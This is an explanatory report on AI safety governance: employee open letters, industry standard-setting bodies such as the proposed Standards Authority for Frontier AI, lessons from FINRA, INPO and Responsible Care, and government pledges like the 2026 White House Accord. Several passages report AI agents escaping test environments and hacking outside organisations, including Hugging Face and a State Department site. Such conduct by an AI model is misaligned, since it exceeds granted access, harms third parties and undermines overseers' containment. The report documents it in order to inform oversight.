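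It is unclear how much the scientists' pledge to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders changed their purchasing. Many large suppliers had screened orders voluntarily since 2009, so a scientist could often keep the pledge without changing supplier, and the signatories set up no public audit of their purchases. In April 2024 the US government announced that it would require recipients of federal research grants to use screened suppliers. The NIH had also used grant conditions in 1976. The 2024 plan came from a presidential order of October 2023, which predated the pledge. Grant conditions can change researchers' practice quickly, but they last only as long as the funder supports them, and in May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the plan.

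### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit, carries a different kind of scientific authority. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. More than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty countries and several international organisations.

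Nobody signs the report as a pledge, and its mandate excludes policy recommendations. That restriction makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document. It also rules out a list like the one in the Asilomar statement that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, which was the part that changed behaviour. An official can cite the 2026 edition to show that safety frameworks are common among developers and that most risk management is still voluntary, but the report does not tell a company what its framework should contain.

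The report therefore influences developers mainly through people and later documents. Bengio, for example, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where experts could write expectations that a regulator would apply. The report's own effect on developers is hard to isolate because the same specialists advise governments, write the evidence reviews and comment on companies' policies.

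### Employees as witnesses

Employees know things about a developer that outside scientists cannot, and the developer needs their work. But they are bound by confidentiality agreements, and many own shares in the company.

The first prominent letter from this group dealt with that constraint. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his equity.

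OpenAI had already begun to retreat, releasing former employees from their exit agreements after press reports about the agreements appeared in May. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. California went further with Senate Bill 53, which protects certain safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers fewer people than the letter proposed, but it includes two of the measures the letter called for. Reporters, the departing employees and state legislators all contributed to that result, and the letter gave them a short list of demands to work from.

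A letter can also show employees of rival companies what their counterparts think. When the US Department of War pressed AI developers to relax their limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They argued that the department was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this tactic would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

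### "Pacing the Frontier"

Pacing the Frontier (2026), another letter from employees of rival companies, applied the same reasoning to the speed of AI development when it appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

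The list had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day. By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. No earlier employee letter had drawn so many senior people from competing developers.

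The letter's careful wording made that breadth possible. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The signatories did disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Some news reports nonetheless presented the letter as a demand to slow down.

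OpenAI and Anthropic gave friendly replies to the employees' call for a slowdown, but neither promised in its statement to slow anything down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI agreed development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when the article appeared.

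OpenAI had just paused some training, but for another reason. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause. The letter did give people at rival companies a common position on what might have to follow. In September Amodei returned to the subject in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. The letter, as well as the summer's incidents, may have influenced both the essay and the promise.

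John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it would establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. But he wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves, before the government became involved. This would have brought the letter closer to the 1974 model, in which the people asking for restraint also practised it.

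### Money and independence

Berg says the public trusted Asilomar because the warning came from the scientists who had every incentive to be left alone. AI employees who ask for limits on their own industry have some of that credibility. It is weaker when the limits would bind competitors equally, because a company then gives up less by supporting them. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement suspected the chief executives who signed it of advertising the power of their products, or of inviting rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Hinton avoided some of this suspicion because he had left Google the same month, saying he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company.

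University scientists also have such ties. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A grant does not show that a researcher's judgement is wrong, but researchers who depend on a developer for money, computing power or access to its models have a reason to avoid a quarrel with it, and readers cannot easily tell whether that affected what they signed. Disclosing these interests would help, though Asilomar's history shows that financial interests can stay out of sight while a consensus is forming.

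AI also lacks an equivalent of the NIH. Public agencies fund a good deal of academic AI research, but frontier developers pay for their largest projects with revenue and investors' money. A developer that ignored an agency's safety guidelines would not lose a grant it needed. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work where economic self-interest was strong. In this respect the companies resemble Genentech, which was not bound by agreement among scientists, more than the university laboratories that observed the moratorium. Biogen accepted outside rules because it wanted to operate near Harvard and MIT and needed Cambridge's permission.

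## How companies build shared standards through industry bodies

Frontier developers are most likely to accept rules they help write, because they do not need a research agency's grants and seldom need a city's permission. Since 2016 they have set up two bodies that work on common practices, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a stricter body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

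### What a coalition adds to separate promises

Companies that write their policies separately use similar words for different things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both call certain thresholds "critical", but attach different duties to them. An industry body can agree on one definition and one way of testing, which lets outsiders compare its members and saves new companies from having to develop their own.

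A coalition also makes it worthwhile to share warnings. A developer might discover a phrasing that gets its model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Rival models may have the same weakness, but warning their developers takes staff time, exposes an embarrassing flaw and brings nothing in return. If every member promises to report such discoveries, each can expect warnings back. Banks have shared information about cyberattacks this way since 1999, through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center.

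Officials find one agreed position easier to deal with than a dozen company policies, but a group's position can be limited to what its least willing member will accept. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on.

Finally, a coalition can refuse to admit a company or expel a member. Customers and regulators can then learn something about a company's conduct from its membership that they could not learn from a promise on its website. But the threat of expulsion works only if members would lose something by leaving.

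### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The partnership soon admitted universities, charities and news organisations, gave non-commercial members as many board seats as companies, and grew to about a hundred partners.

The Partnership on AI has mostly produced guidance, though in 2020 it also launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. In 2023 it published recommendations on synthetic media, which OpenAI and TikTok were among the first to support. That year it also published guidance on releasing foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The release guidance sorts models by their capability and by how openly the developer shares them. It advises developers of the most capable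 models to begin with restricted access and staged release, a practice that OpenAI used in 2019 and few others copied at the time.

Partners do not have to follow this advice. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, writing that it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. A mixed membership let the partnership claim to speak for more than the industry, but it also made firm rules hard to agree on. For example, Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while some member companies sold facial recognition.

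### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after they and three other companies promised the White House that they would set up or join such a body. It is open only to companies that develop and deploy frontier models and can show a strong commitment to safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2025 those six were still the only members, which left out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer.

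In October 2023, the forum and several philanthropic donors created a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Since then the forum has published papers on its members' methods. One, from November 2024, breaks a safety framework into four components: identifying risks, evaluating models, reducing the risks and governing the process. Longer reports in 2025 covered capability tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. The papers give members a shared vocabulary, but they mainly describe current practice and leave each company to choose its own version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all founding members, and their frameworks still differ on when a developer must halt.

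In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse or tamper with models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing this information is the clearest example of something a company could not do alone. The members share it in confidence, however, so outsiders have little way to judge how often they do so or whether it has prevented any harm.

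The forum does not audit its members or fine them. A company that ignored its papers would break no rule.

### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled White House order

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body with more authority. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

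The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and label any model that exceeded certain scores "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit these models, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological capabilities, deception and attempts to bypass guardrails. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

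Recent events had made the companies receptive. In June an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

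The proposal won support from people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency able to block a release from its first day. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory.

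The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. In July, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Officials then circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August, and Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described the White House as still working out its approach.

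Opposition from other technology companies contributed to the effort by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to set shared standards. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly objected to new AI oversight. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, and the three companies set out to do so.

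### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in an essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

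Most of the detail comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her own outlet had not verified it. In 李's fuller account, SAFA would support outside testing before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how each company should carry out its existing voluntary commitments, and certify outside auditors. Certification could matter a great deal because companies that choose their own auditors could otherwise choose lenient ones.

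For chief executive or chair, the working group was considering the investor David Friedberg and political figures from both parties, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped METR's original proposal for safety frameworks. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring technical credibility, but they belong to the small circle that helped developers write their existing policies, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

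The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add its own. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Kahn reported that its director had resigned in July after about three months. The planners had not decided how to divide the work.

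The planners also had to decide which companies SAFA would cover. Hassabis's framework could apply to every frontier-class model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not the developer published its weights. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, but the standards could cover their models once they reached a capability threshold set by SAFA. A company outside the founding group could therefore face a test designed by its rivals. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried instead that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern without solving the problem.

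SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. On 30 November Altman and Amodei published new essays on controlling AI, and neither The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* nor Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, mentions a standards body in its account of them. This is weak evidence, and the plan may be on schedule, since the companies' target ran into early 2027. The Axios reporters listed what had happened since September, including the voluntary White House accord, and found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Amodei, who heads one of the three founding companies, evidently did not expect a private body to be enough. He now wanted Congress to require independent audits, and argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

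### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA has compulsory membership, the power to punish members, and the backing of a federal agency. SAFA's planners would have to obtain each of these or find a substitute.

Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that leaves has to give up that business. Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of dealers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the next year. Joining was optional at first, but the law let members refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. Joining SAFA is voluntary, and the three founders cannot bar a developer that declines from the American market. Hassabis's plan to make tests a condition of release would need a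 law.

FINRA can fine, suspend and expel its members and bar individuals from the industry, but it has a reputation for leniency. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. Stan points out that nobody has said what powers SAFA would have. Its members could agree by contract to pay fines, but a company facing a large one could resign.

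The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. This supervision protects the public if FINRA is too lax and its members if it is unfair. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court reasoned that FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without adequate control. Lawmakers who gave an AI body compulsory powers would have to provide a similar check.

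Congress passed laws that let the SEC delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and the futures regulator supervise a similar body, the National Futures Association. Kahn is therefore not quite right that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate such powers. The SEC's powers concern securities, so Bessent's plan to put AI under the SEC would probably have needed new legislation before it could bind anyone. SAFA, as its founders planned it in September, has no supervising agency.

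The companies mainly copied how FINRA is funded. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren see that dependence as its main weakness.

### INPO: inspection by peers

Two older industries show what can happen when companies regulate themselves without FINRA's legal powers. The first is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined.

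INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches operators at work for a couple of weeks, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public. But the political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's rating by name, so those with poor ratings had to sit among peers who knew about them.

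Those peers had reason to care because, after Three Mile Island, the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could close down the whole industry, which explains Rees's title. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs money.

For several years INPO criticised the way Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant, without much effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management, and within months the company had replaced its top executives. Peer pressure carried much more weight once the regulator had acted.

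Safety indicators improved greatly after INPO began its work. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns, for example, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and utilities lost money whenever a reactor stopped. INPO also misses problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's steel head, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

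INPO keeps its reports secret, which helps plant staff speak openly but leaves the public to take the results on trust. A campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them. A SAFA that kept its reports secret might improve its members' conduct without letting outsiders check it.

INPO's members could also share information more easily than AI developers can. In 1979 American electric utilities were mostly regional monopolies, so a company could show another utility's engineers how it ran its reactor without losing customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and the details of how they train and test models are among their most valuable secrets.

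### Responsible Care: codes without penalties

The chemical industry's programme began in a similar way. In December 1984 a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical producers launched Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in 1988. The association made participation a condition of membership and wrote six codes on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. Members assessed their own progress and no outsider had to verify their reports. The association did not expel companies for failing to follow the codes.

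In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether shared norms and peer pressure improved the conduct of the programme's members, as theories like DiMaggio and Powell's might suggest, or whether companies enjoyed the programme's reputation without doing the work. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that factories release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with those of other factories of its size in the same line of business. They then combined the results for each company and followed the changes from year to year.

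Members of Responsible Care improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to belong, so the comparison does not prove that membership slowed their improvement. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) corrected for that choice and found that members' plants had toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than that of statistically equivalent plants outside the programme.

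In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a large reduction. One likely explanation is that an accident damages the company's plant and injures its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary AI body would be better at encouraging developers to protect their model weights from theft than at persuading them to delay a profitable release for the public's sake.

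Programmes with weak enforcement may also attract companies with poor records. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes and found that heavily polluting companies tended to join where there was no real penalty for misconduct. The exception was a forestry programme that had expelled companies. The chemical association eventually required members to have an outside auditor certify their management systems, with the first round due by the end of 2005.

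### What makes an industry body work

INPO did much better than Responsible Care, and the clearest difference between them is that INPO's own teams visited the plants, while chemical companies assessed their own compliance. Both followed a frightening accident, had an industry's reputation at stake, and had written standards, so those factors do not explain the gap. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would make it more like INPO if the auditors could see models in internal use and companies could not dismiss them for unwelcome findings.

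The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. INPO's ratings went to chief executives and an insurer, and its worst assessments went to company boards. AI has no insurer in a comparable position, but large customers or government buyers could fill that role by making certification a condition of purchase.

A company must also lose more by leaving than by complying. Brokers that leave lose their business and nuclear operators lose their insurance, while chemical companies lost only a trade group's logo and lobbying. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving SAFA would mainly bring embarrassment. That might restrain them while the public is worried about AI, but the penalty would be hard to predict and would fall just when a company had most to gain by breaking a rule.

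Public regulators back both FINRA and INPO, and Peach Bottom suggests that persuasion by peers depends on that backing. The freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026 briefly gave AI developers a similar reason to fear the government, which helps explain why so many of them welcomed Hassabis's proposal a month later. But an improvised order is a poor substitute for a standing power to close a plant, because companies cannot tell which conduct will provoke such an order. By mid-September President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and the threat was much weaker.

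## How governments recognise a practice without legislating

Companies cooperate with officials partly because they fear an improvised government order. But governments have more often encouraged AI safety practices by agreement than by order. Since 2023 they have invited companies to sign pledges, published codes of conduct and set up institutes that test models with the developer's consent.

### What each side offers

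In these arrangements, governments offer companies something in return. Officials can publish a list of signatories, which makes it obvious who hasn't signed. They can give companies a shared text, so that each doesn't have to write its own, and set a date for acting on it. Some governments also offer skilled testers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control that computer. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Government testers may also have classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that company staff seldom have.

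Voluntary cooperation with companies gives governments access and speed. Few laws entitle officials to examine an unreleased model, so they usually depend on the developer for access. A pledge also takes weeks or months to arrange, while a statute can take years. When the Biden administration recruited more signatories in September 2023, it presented the pledges as steps to take "now" while it worked on regulation, according to its fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

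In return, companies hope for predictable treatment. In early August 2026, after the freeze on Anthropic's models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the meeting as an attempt to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Companies also get a say in the wording of the rules. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, argues that this gives them less reason to fight the rules, although only reputation and public scrutiny hold them to the rules.

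### Seven instruments

In July 2023, seven companies made the first of these pledges, eight commitments to the White House that included testing models before release and protecting their weights. That October the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct with eleven recommended actions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares national policies, later added a questionnaire about how developers apply the code, and it publishes their answers.

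| Instrument | Signatories | Main duties | Who checks | Deadline | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models before release, share information on risks, protect weights | No official body | None | None stated |
| G7 code (October 2023) and OECD reporting (2025) | Open to any developer; about 20 organisations in the first round of reports | Manage risks throughout a model's life and answer the questionnaire | The OECD publishes answers but does not audit them | April 2025 for the first reports | None |
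| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Companies themselves, with some disclosure to governments | February 2025 | None stated |
| Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes (from 2023) | Anthropic and OpenAI in the first US agreements (2024); several developers in the UK | Give testers access to major models | Government testers | Usually before release | None made public |
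| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Open to frontier developers | Submit unreleased models for assessment | US government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None; the order rules out licensing |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | 6 companies | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
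| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 governments, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups, on Canada's count | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down | Evaluators and national authorities, with no body assigned to check the Call itself | None | None |

The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise in the table: companies agree to stop developing a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, and no government is responsible for objecting when a company weakens its framework.

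Government staff examine models directly only under the testing agreements and Executive Order 14409. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. The 2026 order created a more regular procedure for such reviews. Liu calls it the first federal review framework for frontier models and says its 30-day limit reflects a fear that a longer review would slow American innovation.

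Nolan reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the White House for keeping the details of this procedure private. The secrecy also makes the practice harder to spread, because developers outside the White House meeting cannot copy a procedure they have not read, as any company could with METR's published templates.

### How the 2026 incidents changed officials' demands

The order places the government's examination just before release. The incidents of summer 2026 happened at an earlier stage, while companies were still testing their models. In July, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments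 and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident that happened during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A government review of the finished model might have shown that it could hack, but would have revealed little about whether the company's test environment could contain it. These incidents also didn't fit the usual picture of misuse, in which a malicious person asks a model for help.

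The 2023 White House commitments listed a model's ability to copy itself among the capabilities to test. By September 2026 officials were asking companies to control what models did. The White House Accord requires controls during training as well as deployment, and companies must ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine links this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The link is inferred from timing, but it is convincing because the wording closely matches the companies' accidents.

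Officials also began to ask for prompt reports of accidents. On 4 October President Trump created a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now prefers for AI. He appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups the task force will consult. Two weeks later Clayton said in a television interview that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He made incident reporting a central priority, and the task force was considering whether to make it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

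Clayton's example was an incident on the government's own website, where Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. He said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He made these remarks in an interview and they did not set a rule, but they went further than the text the companies had signed, which has no provision on reporting accidents to the government.

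### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It rests on four layers of control. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies gave each layer a date, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as the first official deadlines for the accord's central goals. CNA gives the details:

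1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. Companies must announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Companies must form it by 31 December.
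3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Companies must hire one by 31 December.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them. Companies aim for it to review compliance by 31 January.

The dates make a breach easier to notice, because in January a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. But the auditors can start work a month before the companies have to finish their minimum standards, so at first they may have little to measure a company against. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards but set no date for finishing them.

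The National Law Review identifies auditor independence as the accord's weakest point. The accord sets no auditor qualifications, test methods or conflict-of-interest rules, and the government neither chooses nor approves the auditors. A company can hire and pay its own auditor and need not publish the findings. The accord also does not say what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so a committee could accept management's reply to an alarming report and still comply.

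It is unclear whether the accord strengthened or weakened the government's position. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the White House "went in the other direction" after its June order by endorsing corporate "self-policing". In June the government asked to examine models itself, but in September it accepted auditors chosen by the developers. However, the accord did not repeal the June order, and it applies to more of a company's work than a pre-release review does, since it covers training and gives directors a role.

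The accord also includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The companies promised to take the steps whether or not that happens. The Super Intelligence Force had 120 days from 4 October to give the president its recommendations, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' last deadline. When officials decide whether to propose something firmer, they will therefore know whether the companies met most of their deadlines. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments like these can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

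### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting followed talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. In September, 21 countries and the European Union had issued a joint statement on AI without companies. In Paris, companies and governments both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

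The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites as groundwork the commitments sixteen companies made at Seoul and the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the code of conduct. By citing them, officials gave two older voluntary texts some of the standing that comes from official recognition. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is too broad, given the earlier commitments at Seoul.

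The signatories made three joint commitments:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models.
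- They will share information on serious incidents and build early-warning systems.

Several promises are weaker in the text than in press accounts. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Developers that already admit outside evaluators can carry on as before, and others can argue that their existing practice is enough. The signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and will explore whether an international mechanism would help. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which means little in a country that has no such standards.

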